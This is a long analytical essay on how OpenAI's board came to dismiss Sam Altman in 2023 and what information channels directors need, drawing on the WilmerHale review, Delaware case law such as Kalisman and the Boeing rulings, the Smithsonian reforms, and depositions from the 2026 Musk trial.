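Toner is not a perfectly reliable source. She also said on the podcast that Y Combinator, a start-up investor that Altman used to run, had fired him. Its co-founder Paul Graham replied that Y Combinator had only asked Altman to choose between that job and OpenAI, and that Altman had agreed to step aside. But Toner was repeating press reports about Y Combinator, whereas she was on OpenAI's board during the events she described there.

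### The WilmerHale review and the new board's reply

Bret Taylor, OpenAI's new chair, said in a statement to the podcast that the company was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues" and pointed to an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale. He added that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement. Transformer noted that Taylor did not address any of Toner's specific claims. The employees' support is a reasonable argument for keeping Altman as chief executive, but most of them had no way to know what he had told the board.

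Taylor and his fellow director Larry Summers gave a fuller answer in The Economist, where Toner and McCauley had published an article accusing Altman of undermining oversight. The Decoder reports that they rejected the accusations and wrote that both women had given "ample input" to the review. Like Altman, they defended the ChatGPT launch by describing it as a research project built on an existing model. They also said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" in six months of nearly daily contact.

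This last point deserves some weight, because Taylor and Summers were describing their own experience and had the power to dismiss Altman. The old board's difficulties might have come partly from a bad relationship. But Altman had just briefly lost his job over his candour with directors and had a strong reason to be candid with the new ones, so his behaviour in 2024 is poor evidence of what he told other people in 2022.

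The WilmerHale review is the most thorough investigation anyone has made of the dismissal. A committee consisting of Taylor and Summers hired the firm on 8 December 2023. Its lawyers went through more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024, which the blog post reproduces. Its main findings were these:

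- A breakdown in trust between the board and Altman led to the dismissal.
- The board's public statement of 17 November accurately described its decision and its reasons.
- Worries about the safety or security of products, the speed of development, the company's finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners did not prompt the decision.
- The board acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.
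- The board had the authority to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

WilmerHale's findings give each side some support. The firm accepted that the directors dismissed Altman for the reason they gave publicly, that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but it did not say whether they were correct. Its list of things that did not cause the dismissal does not include statements to the board, which are what Toner complained about, so Taylor's use of the list does not answer her.

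The finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" is also weaker than it sounds. According to the blog post, WilmerHale probably meant that the law did not require the board to dismiss him. Directors might still be legally free to keep a chief executive who failed to mention a product launch, a safety breach and an investment fund.

The finding that Altman had no chance to respond is more damaging to the old board. Each of the four episodes has at least one possible innocent explanation, and the obvious way to test it was to ask him and then check his answer. The directors feared that he would use any warning to undermine them. They may have been right, but not asking him weakened their case.

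Critics have focused on the secrecy of the full report. Toner and McCauley complained that OpenAI gave few specifics and did not show the report to employees, the press or the public. Zilis testified that what concerned her "more than anything else" about the aftermath was that, in her view, OpenAI had not told the public what really happened. The blog post is less critical. It argues that companies rarely publish internal investigations and that the directors who dismissed Altman had not given many specifics either.

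That is a fair reply to the charge that OpenAI behaved unusually, but it does not make the summary more informative. The board wrote it after deciding to keep Altman and had good reason to word it carefully. Taylor and Summers presumably knew what WilmerHale had found about the three GPT-4 features and the test in India, if it looked into them, and they concluded that he should stay. Outsiders can infer that they saw nothing they considered bad enough to dismiss him for, but the incidents may still have happened.

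### Altman's testimony

When Altman testified in May 2026, Molo listed the witnesses who had said Altman lied to or misled them, including Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati. Altman said he was not aware of their testimony but disagreed with it, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). He did not accept that the board had dismissed him for lying, and attributed the dispute to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. He told his own lawyer, "I feel badly for the misunderstandings."

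Altman also doubted that candour was the board's full reason for dismissing him. Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026) quotes his explanation that "they asked me to come back the next morning". This inference is not very strong, since the directors were facing a revolt by then, and people often reverse a decision because of its consequences while still believing in their reasons for it. When Molo asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said that he typically did, though he had told the occasional lie.

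Altman testified that when the directors dismissed him, they said only that he had not been consistently candid and refused to explain, which left him very little to answer. By the time of the trial, however, Toner's list had been public for two years and Hagey's for one. He explained the Startup Fund in some detail, but press reports of his testimony include no comparable answer about the approvals or the Indian test, possibly because nobody asked him.

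Long before the trial, Altman had offered what may be the most plausible defence. At Davos in January 2024 he said that the board had been neglected, as Fortune reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s board was ‘sort of just neglected’* (2024). Neglect would explain why nobody filled three empty board seats in 2023 and why directors learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. It explains less well the claim that the DSB had approved three features when it had approved one, because neglect usually leaves a board without information rather than with a specific false number.

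## Directors' legal right to information and channels that bypass the chief executive

Delaware law gave each of OpenAI's directors a right to inspect the nonprofit's records, so they did not have to wait for Altman to inform them. Toner used something like this right when she asked for the safety panel's approvals. But the right is of limited use to a director who does not know that the documents exist, so boards also need people who will bring them bad news unasked.

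### What a director may inspect

Section 220(d) of Delaware's corporation statute, as published by Counsel Stack, lets any director examine the corporation's books and records, and its "other corporate records", for a purpose reasonably related to being a director. If the corporation refuses, the director can sue in the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, where the corporation must prove that the purpose is improper. Shareholders who seek records must prove that their purpose is proper, and amendments in 2025 largely limited them to formal documents such as minutes and board papers.

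OpenAI, Inc. is a "nonstock" corporation because it has no shareholders. *The 2010 Nonstock Amendments to Delaware's General Corporation Law* (2020) calls section 114 of the statute a "translator" for such corporations. Under Delaware Code's *§ 114. Application of chapter to nonstock corporations* (2024), references to directors generally mean the members of a nonstock corporation's governing body, with some listed exceptions. Section 220 is not one of the exceptions, so a charity's director has the same inspection right as a company's.

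Directors of a nonprofit parent face an extra difficulty in getting information about its subsidiaries. The shareholders' part of section 220 covers the records of subsidiaries that a corporation controls, but the directors' part does not mention subsidiaries. OpenAI's directors sat on the charity's board, and most of what they later complained of not knowing had happened in the company below it. Because the charity controlled the company, a majority of the board could order it to produce its records, but a single director acting alone would have had a less certain claim to them.

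Directors seldom have to sue for information, which Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains Director Right To Information* attributes to the breadth of their right to it. Citing one of the few cases, *Chammas v. NavLink* (2016), it advises directors to ask for what they need rather than for "all communications". Directors who know what to look for can obtain a lot. After John Schnatter lost his job as chief executive of the pizza company Papa John's, he remained a director and demanded documents about his removal. The court ordered other directors to produce messages from their personal email accounts and phones, according to Fox Rothschild's *Chancery Addresses Directors' Rights to Inspect Books and Records of Delaware Corporation*. A board that dismisses its chief executive but keeps him as a director should therefore expect him to read its emails. OpenAI's directors removed Altman from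 the board when they fired him.

Jason Kalisman's experience at Morgans Hotel Group better shows how much the right to information helps a director when the others want to withhold it. His investment firm was the largest shareholder, and in March 2013 it announced that it would nominate its own candidates for the board. The other directors then worked in secret on a deal to transfer a Miami Beach hotel and a subsidiary to companies tied to one of them, in exchange for securities. When Kalisman asked, the company's lawyer told him that no transaction was under consideration. On a Friday he received eleven documents totaling 385 pages, followed by another 77 pages from a committee's advisers. The board approved the deal the next afternoon, with only Kalisman voting against it.

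He sued, and the company refused to show him its lawyers' advice. Laster (2013), in *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al*, called a director's right to information "essentially unfettered in nature" and ordered the company to hand over the advice from before the vote. Travis Laster, a judge of the Court of Chancery, recognised three limits on access to legal advice:

- The director may have agreed in advance to receive less.
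- The board may openly form a committee, which can keep its own lawyers' advice to itself while it works.
- The company may withhold advice once it and the director are so clearly opponents that he cannot expect its lawyers to be acting for him.

Kalisman won, but 18 days after the vote. He had also asked exactly the right question beforehand and received a false answer.

The ruling also applies to Altman and Brockman, who were OpenAI directors in 2023. Until the dispute was in the open, they had the same claim as the other directors to the board's papers and its lawyers' advice. Directors who wanted to investigate Altman without letting him read the legal advice could have openly formed a committee, which would have warned him, or consulted their own lawyers.

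### What officers must tell the board

Directors do not have to verify everything they hear. Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* makes them "fully protected in relying in good faith" on the corporation's records, on reports from its officers and employees, and on outside experts chosen with reasonable care. This protection also applies in a nonstock corporation unless its certificate of incorporation provides otherwise.

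Part-time directors could hardly serve without a rule that lets them rely on what executives tell them. The rule protects them from liability, but it doesn't protect the organisation from the effects of false information. If Altman wrongly told the directors that the safety panel had approved three features, those who believed him had probably done all that the law required, but the features would have been no safer.

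The protection weakens once directors have reason to doubt the person they are relying on. Under *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Laster, 2023), boards may assume employees are honest only if they have no grounds to suspect deception. By late 2023, four of OpenAI's directors believed they had such grounds. They could still have kept Altman, but continuing to take his word without checking it would have been risky.

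Officers have their own duty to inform the board. In *City of Fort Myers v. Haley* (2020), Delaware's Supreme Court considered the case of John Haley, who was negotiating a merger as chief executive of the consulting firm Towers Watson. He did not tell his directors that a large shareholder of the other company had shown him a proposal that could multiply his pay if he ran the combined business. The directors knew that he would probably run it and that the job would pay more, but the court let the case proceed because the directors might well have wanted to know how much he stood to gain. The test is whether the information is relevant and important enough to matter to directors making the decision. Similarly, OpenAI's board knew about the Startup Fund but not who owned it.

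Haley had a personal interest in a decision already before his board. The McDonald's ruling applies more broadly. It concerned the company's head of human resources, whom shareholders accused of ignoring sexual harassment and committing it himself. Laster held that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information within their areas and report warning signs upward. He defined a warning sign broadly enough to include information the board would want to have.

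On that definition, Altman should probably have told the board about ChatGPT's launch. But the duty is much wider than the liability, because an officer is liable only for bad faith, such as consciously ignoring a warning sign. A chief executive who honestly thinks a launch is minor has not acted in bad faith. The directors of McDonald's were not held liable either, because Laster dismissed the claims against them on 1 March 2023 (Goodwin 2023).

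These duties come from court decisions, so section 114 does not settle whether they bind a charity's officers. Delaware's Supreme Court held in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) that corporate principles generally govern charitable corporations, whose directors have a special duty to advance the charity's purpose. A charity's officers therefore probably have to keep its board at least as well informed as a hotel company's officers must keep theirs. The larger difference is who can enforce the duty. Shareholders brought the claims against Haley and the McDonald's executive, but a charity has no shareholders, so enforcement falls to the attorney general or the board itself. By the time a board discovers what it was not told, it has usually lost its best chance to act, and its practical sanction is to dismiss the chief executive.

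David Schizer, the governance expert hired by Musk's lawyers, testified about custom more than law. Again asked to assume certain facts, he said it was unacceptable for Altman not to give the board complete and reliable information, according to The Mendocino Voice. Any expert would probably have told a jury the same. Schizer had spent three years running a nonprofit with more than a thousand employees, and he estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 on the case.

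OpenAI's lawyer suggested that Schizer was unqualified because he knew nothing about AI. Schizer replied that he did not need to know about AI to evaluate a board's responsibilities. He was right about responsibilities in general, but deciding whether a particular chatbot was significant enough to report takes some technical judgment, and Altman defended himself on that point.

### From *Caremark* to Boeing

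Directors' duty of oversight goes back to *Caremark* (1996), which concerned a healthcare company whose employees had paid doctors for referring patients. William Allen, then the head of the Court of Chancery, wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure a reporting system exists. He set the standard for liability so high that courts dismissed most such suits early for the next two decades.

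*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was an exception. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its managers had known of positive tests. According to the complaint, no board committee dealt with food safety, and no rule required managers to report on it to the board. Managers had given the directors some favourable news about food safety but left out much less favourable reports. Delaware's Supreme Court allowed the suit to continue. The managers' procedures for complying with food regulations did not show that the board had its own system for hearing about a risk that could destroy the company.

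Boeing's directors faced a similar suit after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. The court listed four failings in 2021, which Mondaq's *Boeing decision suggests importance of board oversight over critical risks and operations* summarises:

- No committee had direct responsibility for monitoring aircraft safety.
- The board did not regularly discuss safety until after the second crash.
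- No process required management to keep the board informed about safety.
- The board left compliance with critical safety rules to management's discretion.

Boeing's managers sometimes mentioned safety to the directors, but in the court's view such updates could not replace a reporting system, because managers chose when to give them and tended to pass on good news. When managers decide what to report, directors learn about a problem only if the people who may have caused it choose to tell them. Kramer Levin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Allows Caremark Claim to Proceed Against Boeing Directors* notes that the court was taking the shareholders' allegations as true, as it must at that stage. The case settled before a trial could test them.

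OpenAI's old board compares poorly with this standard. Safety was at least as central to OpenAI's mission as it was to Boeing's business, but nobody has published a rule requiring Altman to report product launches or breaches of the safety process to the board. If the board had no such rule by the end of 2022, seven years after OpenAI's founding, the directors share the blame for what they were not told.

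The directors would probably not have been liable. *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn 2026), a later decision by Morgan Zurn, the judge in the first Boeing case, distinguishes overseeing business risk, which directors may handle as they think best, from overseeing compliance with the law. In 2022, few laws dealt specifically with releasing a chatbot. A charity's mission is arguably a legal obligation in itself, which would make neglecting it more than a business risk, but courts have not had to decide that for an AI developer.

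The 2026 case is also the best available evidence of how well a board-level system works. Under the earlier settlement, Boeing received $237.5 million and agreed to create an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors. The committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Its regular papers covered defects, recent incidents and employees' safety concerns, and management was supposed to report significant incidents within 24 hours or as soon as reasonably practicable.

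In January 2024 a door panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Boeing's workers had removed four bolts to repair some rivets and had not put them back or recorded removing them. The directors had received many reports about poor parts, inexperienced workers and missing paperwork, but none about the bolts, because nobody knew they were missing. Zurn dismissed the suit. She found that the board had been attentive to safety and that the reports contained no warning of continuing violations or of a disaster it had a duty to prevent.

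That seems fair to the directors but is less comforting to passengers. A reporting system passes on what somebody in the organisation has noticed and written down. It helps when a chief executive keeps known facts from the board, but much less when the chief executive has not heard of the problem either.

### Why a right to ask is not enough

A sceptic could say that directors with such strong rights have only themselves to blame if they are uninformed. Toner got the GPT-4 documents she asked for, and a court would almost certainly have backed a director who demanded the Startup Fund's ownership records.

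A director has to name the information she wants. If she asks for everything, a court may tell her that she should have been more specific, but she can't ask specifically about Microsoft's test of a model in India if she doesn't know it happened. General questions solve this problem only if people answer them honestly, as Kalisman found. A specific request, such as a sudden demand for the records of an investment fund, also shows the chief executive what the director suspects.

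If a standing rule requires management to report certain kinds of event, a director can enforce it without suspecting or accusing anyone. A blank report also counts as a statement that there was nothing to report. If the quarterly list of exceptions to the safety process is blank and a director later learns of one from that quarter, she has a document naming the person who reported none.

But the board still needs at least one other source that would reveal a breach.

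### Auditors, lawyers, employees and the board's own staff

Since 2002, federal law has required a listed company's audit committee to hire and oversee the outside auditor. The committee must also have a way to receive employees' complaints about the accounts. Most of these rules do not cover charities. California requires charities with annual revenue of $2 million or more to have an audit committee on which staff members cannot serve. An auditor who answers to such a committee is probably most boards' strongest independent source of information, but only about money. Auditors look for dealings between an organisation and its executives, so of the OpenAI episodes, an auditor was most likely to catch the Startup Fund. An audit of the accounts would not have covered the launch of ChatGPT.

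The general counsel, the organisation's chief lawyer, knows about a wider range of trouble. Under professional rules in most American states, the lawyer's client is the organisation, not its chief executive, and a lawyer who learns of serious lawbreaking may have to report it to the board. But the chief executive usually hires the general counsel, sets their pay and works with them every day. Morgans Hotel Group's lawyer misled a director whom the rest of the board wanted to keep out. A general counsel is more likely to speak up if they can be dismissed only with the board's consent and if the independent directors meet them alone at fixed times, so that a private conversation does not look disloyal.

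Such meetings would also let a board check claims about what the lawyer had said or approved. Murati, for example, said that Altman falsely told her the lawyer had given legal clearance.

Employees often learn of problems first, and several OpenAI executives did eventually approach directors privately. A formal reporting line is meant to make reaching directors depend less on courage and personal connections. Its design matters, as Boeing's "Speak Up" programme shows. In December 2023, a month before the panel blew off, the safety committee learned that employees had filed fewer reports than in 2022. Either there was less to report or employees had less faith in reporting, and directors could not tell which from the total. They would have to read a sample of the reports, or visit the factory and ask.

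A board can also employ its own staff. Economists and lawyers have proposed permanent offices for directors, and one American institution set one up after a scandal.

### The Smithsonian's Regents

The Smithsonian Institution runs the national museums in Washington. Its board, the Regents, consists of the Chief Justice, the Vice President, six members of Congress and nine private citizens. Lawrence Small, a former banker, became the Smithsonian's chief executive, or Secretary, in 2000. He resigned in March 2007 after The Washington Post published details of his pay and expenses.

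The Regents commissioned an independent review under Charles Bowsher, a former head of the federal government's audit office. In its report that June, his committee found that Small had dealt with only a few senior executives and discouraged people who disagreed with him. The officials best placed to warn the Regents, including the general counsel and the inspector general (the internal investigator), lacked the direct access to them that they needed. Small had also been away for about 400 working days in seven years, on holiday or on business for outside companies whose boards paid him $5.7 million.

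Bowsher's committee blamed the Regents as well as Small, because they had failed to ask for information they needed. Some of what went wrong had little to do with secrecy. The inspector general had already reviewed Small's expenses and questioned about $90,000 of them, but the Regents at first accepted the spending. They deferred to the chief executive even though they had information from another source.

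The reforms gave the inspector general, general counsel and chief financial officer direct access to the Regents, who also set up an office with its own staff, separate from the Secretary's. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal bodies for Congress, found that 30 of the 42 planned reforms were in place by May 2008 and 39 by December 2009. It had also made four recommendations of its own, including that the Regents decide what to do about members who persistently neglected their duties and that they eventually evaluate whether the reforms were working. The Regents had carried out only one of the four by the end of 2009.

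The Regents were thus quicker to create channels than to check whether people used them well. The general counsel may now call a Regent, but finding out how often he or she does, and what happens next, would take more than a count of reforms. Still, a future Secretary who wanted to keep the Regents uninformed would need the cooperation of several more people than Small did.

### OpenAI's channels since 2024

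When Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, OpenAI announced several governance changes, including stricter rules on conflicts of interest and an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The company did not say in the announcement who would read reports to the hotline. In May the board created a Safety and Security Committee, which included Altman. He left the committee in September, when OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter with the power to delay a release. Company leaders would brief the committee on their safety evaluations.

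That arrangement gave the committee real authority, but the information still came from management. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) explains that OpenAI's Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to send a case to the company's leaders and the board. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board, and nothing in OpenAI's published framework protected them from removal. The board therefore depended on the chief executive's own appointees for the information it needed to counterbalance him.

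Caputo proposed that the board should ratify appointments to the group, that members should be protected from dismissal, and that funding for safety work should not depend on the company's growth. He concedes that these measures would slow some decisions, but that seems a small drawback compared with a safety reviewer having to contradict the person who can replace her. Board ratification may be the weakest of the three, since part-time directors would probably approve most nominees.

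*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes changing corporate law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI start-up. OpenAI already has one, so its directors would benefit more from a legal rule on what information the committee must receive and from whom. Boeing's settlement came closer to this by imposing reporting requirements along with the committee.

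The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have opposed OpenAI's recapitalisation in October 2025, and used that power to obtain written terms. The terms keep the safety committee, which can halt a release, at the nonprofit. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company but, as an observer, receives what the company's directors receive. The nonprofit had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including the chair, did not sit on the company's board. Christiano's appointment in September 2026 met this requirement several weeks before the deadline. The company's directors may consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

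These terms give the nonprofit's directors better access to the company's boardroom than their predecessors had to a subsidiary's files. But an observer who receives everything the company's directors receive still depends on papers that management wrote. If Altman left a test in India out of those papers, Kolter and Christiano would miss it along with everyone else. The attorneys general have arranged to be notified of changes in governance, which is useful for a charity with no shareholders, but they will not hear about a particular model unless somebody tells them.

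California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, created a more direct channel. It requires the largest AI developers to let employees who work on serious safety risks report concerns anonymously. The developer must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but must withhold a report from any officer or director accused in it. Of all the channels at OpenAI, this comes closest to what the 2022 board lacked, because an employee decides what to report and the chief executive has no right to see a complaint about himself. But it covers only grave risks, so the directors would not have learned about the Startup Fund through it.

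| Source | Who controls it | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group, as of October 2024 | The chief executive appoints its members after consulting the board | Company leaders, and the board if the group refers a case |
| Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board; company leaders brief the committee |
| Committee chair as observer at the company | The nonprofit's board | The chair, who gets the papers that the company's directors get |
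| Anonymous reports under California law | Employees decide what to report | The company's officers and directors, except anyone accused |

Outside auditors could soon give OpenAI's directors another source of information. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that OpenAI and five other companies had agreed to hire such auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). How much this helps the directors will depend on who chooses the auditor and who receives the findings first. If management chooses the auditor and receives the findings first, the audit will be one more report that reaches the board through the chief executive. If the Safety and Security Committee hires the auditor and meets it without executives present, as an audit committee does with its accountants, the directors will have a technical source chosen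 by them rather than by management. They would also need their own staff to read the results closely between meetings.

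## Relationships: whom directors can call

An outside auditor may tell directors that something is wrong, but it can't run the organisation after they dismiss the person responsible, so directors also need people they can call. To check what the chief executive says, they need a few people who saw what happened and will talk about it in private. To carry out a decision that the chief executive opposes, they need a successor, senior staff and major backers to go along with it in public. Someone who helps directors check the facts may not help them carry out the decision. In November 2023, Mira Murati, an executive who had provided much of the evidence used by OpenAI's directors, was the first person to sign a letter against them.

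### Who holds a charity's relationships

In a charity, the chief executive usually holds most of the relationships. Robert Herman and Richard Heimovics, two American management scholars, asked chief executives, board chairs and senior staff about successful and unsuccessful critical events in their organisations. All three groups tended to hold the chief executive mainly responsible for the result, although on paper the board outranks her. Herman and Heimovics also compared executives reputed to be especially effective with a more ordinary group. The effective ones put more work into leading their boards, and they cultivated informal networks outside the organisation. *What Nonprofit Executives Want and What They Get from Board Members* places this "executive-centered" view at the opposite end of a range from models in which the board's values are supreme and the executive has little part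 in governance.

Herman and Heimovics measured people's beliefs about responsibility, which may have been unfair to some boards. But those beliefs matter in a dispute, because a donor who thinks the chief executive built the charity will phone her first when she loses her job, whoever did the work. Herman and Heimovics's advice to executives also has a drawback. A chief executive who leads her board well and knows everyone worth knowing is good for the charity in most years, but she always makes the board more dependent on her.

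### Friends of the chief executive, and friends of her deputies

*Collaboration in the boardroom* (Westphal, 1999), a survey of 243 chief executives and 564 outside directors, found that social ties between the two groups can increase a board's involvement and the company's performance, because people who know each other exchange advice more often. This fits Adams and Ferreira's model, in which a chief executive tells more to directors who are reluctant to overrule her. But a director who sees the chief executive socially may hear a great deal from her and still have no other source to check it against.

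Fracassi and Tate (2012) found in *External Networking* that companies with powerful chief executives add more directors who already have ties to the chief executive. These appointments can have innocent explanations, such as saving the cost of a search, but Fracassi and Tate also found that such ties weaken monitoring and lower the company's value.

Fan, Boateng and colleagues (2019), in *Board-CEO friendship ties and firm value*, reached a similar result with 1,696 listed American companies between 2000 and 2014. They counted a director as a friend if he or she shared an educational background or a social organisation with the chief executive, which is a crude measure because people with such a connection may not be friends. Companies with more of these ties tended to be worth less. The loss was smaller in large, diversified and research-heavy companies, where a chief executive needs more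 advice. Purely professional ties did no harm. The most convincing evidence comes from directors who died or retired, because companies mostly do not choose when that happens. Value rose by 3.21% when the departing director was a friend, relative to other departures.

*Will Disclosure of Friendship Ties between Directors and CEOs Yield Perverse Effects?* reports an experiment with 56 experienced directors that comes closer to showing cause. Directors who were friends with the chief executive were more willing to approve cuts in research spending that raised short-term earnings. Friendship with the chief executive seems to help directors advise her but make them worse at stopping her, so Westphal's finding does not contradict the others.

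Directors' ties to executives below the chief executive look more useful for oversight. Hoitash and Mkrtchyan (2022), in *Internal governance and outside directors' connections to non-director executives*, found that companies with such ties had fewer accounting corrections and made better decisions about replacing the chief executive. Their earlier summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Directors’ Ties to Non-CEO Executives* (2019), counts a tie if the director and executive once worked together elsewhere or both sit on another company's board. Only 24% of companies had at least one such tie between 2001 and 2015. Boards with these ties were more likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor performance. Companies where a director had a tie to the finance chief faced fewer lawsuits over their accounts, especially where a powerful chief executive could have pressed the finance chief to manipulate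 earnings.

Companies with powerful chief executives were also less likely to appoint these directors. Combined with Fracassi and Tate's result, this suggests that the boards most in need of an independent source tend to gain friends of the chief executive rather than of her deputies. The evidence is still mostly correlation, since well-run companies may both appoint directors with ties to deputies and replace weak chief executives. It also concerns ties that began outside the company, such as having once shared an office, which are stronger than those a director forms by meeting a deputy over lunch four times a year.

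### The best-connected outside director

Among OpenAI's independent directors, Adam D'Angelo seems to have had the most useful contacts of his own. Heath, in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes Toner's deposition on how the board learned that Altman owned the Startup Fund. Founders and investors at a dinner began asking D'Angelo how the fund was structured. He emailed the board and some executives, and the replies included the fact that Altman owned it. A director from another field would probably not have been at that dinner.

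In April 2023 Altman emailed the directors that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and suggested that he leave. Toner objected that the board had already agreed that the limit was a company training its own frontier models, which D'Angelo's company, Quora, was not doing. Brockman then offered another reason, that D'Angelo's dual role as customer and director was causing communication difficulties inside OpenAI. Toner concluded that the two men were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had become more active. That is her inference, and staff may have been unsure whether D'Angelo was asking them questions as a customer or as a director. Still, Brockman was objecting to the kind of contact that lets a director hear from employees.

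The board also failed to add anyone with similar reach among safety researchers. It considered Paul Christiano, who joined in 2026, along with Dan Hendrycks, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner said that Altman stalled, contributed to a deadlock and mostly proposed people from commercial start-ups. Altman also wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to Will Hurd's presidential campaign while expecting Hurd to return as a director. He dropped the idea after D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner said it seemed very inappropriate.

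### The Sutskever memo

Toner testified that Altman's dismissal began when Sutskever reached out to talk about his serious concerns, according to Robertson and colleagues. She and Sutskever had not been close. Sutskever said in his deposition on 1 October 2025 that he had interacted infrequently with Toner and McCauley in the year of the dismissal, and that he saw McCauley at the office about as often as the board met. He believed that Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time. The directors therefore got some of their most important evidence through a relationship that had been serious for only weeks.

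After several conversations, D'Angelo or all three independent directors (he could not remember which) asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent all three directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear, and he used self-deleting email because he feared a leak. He also wrote a memo criticising Brockman.

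Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever had not checked her reports with the colleagues they concerned:

- He wrote that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had this from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap.
- He wrote that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman. Murati had told him so, and he did not ask Brockman.
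- He wrote that Altman had lied to Murati about whether Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review. He did not ask Kwon, and did not know whether the model had in fact gone through the Deployment Safety Board.
- He described retaliation against Murati for criticising Altman. Diane Yoon, who ran human resources, had sat in on meetings between them. He did not speak to Yoon either.

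When a lawyer asked why he had not talked to the people named, Sutskever said it had not occurred to him. He had fully believed Murati. In the memo he had suggested that the directors speak to certain colleagues, including the research executive Bob McGrew, but he did not know whether anyone had. He now regards secondhand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

That admission is damaging because the two executives had seemed to corroborate each other, and where Sutskever was repeating Murati, the directors had only one witness. Sutskever also had complaints of his own, notably that Altman had told him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Toner said in her 2024 interview that both executives had described their own experiences to the directors and sent documentation. Screenshots are better evidence than memory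 because they preserve what somebody wrote at the time, but whoever supplies them chooses which part of the conversation to show.

The memo's weaknesses hurt the board's case less than one might expect. In a deposition that Heath also quotes, McCauley confirmed six incidents that contributed to the dismissal. The directors knew about five of them, including the ChatGPT launch and the deadlock over new directors, from their own dealings or from other sources. Only the sixth, the GPT-4 Turbo claim, clearly relied on Murati's material. But according to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Toner testified that what Murati and Sutskever told the directors had materially advanced the board's own concerns. The directors had grounds for the dismissal before they heard from the two executives, but they might not have acted on those grounds alone.

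In Transformer's transcript of the interview, Toner says that the executives had not felt comfortable speaking earlier, and that employees feared Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. According to Keach Hagey's account, as summarised by Zvi Mowshowitz, Altman responded to Murati's criticism by bringing Yoon, the head of human resources, to his one-to-one meetings with Murati until Murati said she would not share her feedback with the board. A manager in a dispute with a deputy might well want a witness. Yoon could have told the directors whether that was Altman's reason or whether he was putting pressure on Murati.

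Criticising Altman to his face did not always end a career, though criticising him to his board may have felt much more dangerous. In September 2022 Murati wrote a list of complaints about his management and apparently gave it to him directly. She complained of constant panic and shifting priorities, and asked him to raise concerns with her instead of letting her hear them from others. More than a year later she was still chief technology officer.

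### The board's contacts from 17 to 21 November 2023

The directors told almost nobody in advance except their lawyers. On 16 November, the four of them signed the document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. According to Hagey, they were counting on her support but did not tell her why they had dismissed him. They said little to anyone else, partly because they wanted to protect her as a source. Mowshowitz points out that the wish to protect her does not explain why they couldn't give their reasons to Murati herself.

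Sutskever worked among the staff and was the board's best link to them. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, so he had had time to think about how employees would react. He could hardly have asked them, and he wrongly expected them not to feel strongly either way. His mistake suggests that daily contact with employees is not enough to predict what they will do.

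The executive team then told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner answered that it would be consistent. Her point was defensible in principle, because a charity's purpose can outlive the company it controls. Sutskever himself could imagine extreme circumstances in which it would be true, though he did not think it was true in November 2023. But it was a terrible reply to people whose support the board badly needed. The directors could not rely on the company's lawyers either. Robison (2023) reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* that Toner later said one of the lawyers had tried to pressure her through intimidation.

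That weekend the directors held a call with Anthropic, the rival that former OpenAI employees had founded, about merging the two companies and letting Anthropic's leaders take over. Drew notes in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that this could have put Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in charge. Sutskever recalled that Anthropic was excited but raised practical obstacles, and that the talks ended almost at once. He was very unhappy about the idea and thought the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. He did not know which side had approached the other. Marketing AI Institute reports that Toner publicly disputed his account. Amodei had at least held a senior job at OpenAI, so he knew the organisation better than most outsiders. But the board needed to calm its staff, and a merger with a competitor was unlikely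 to help.

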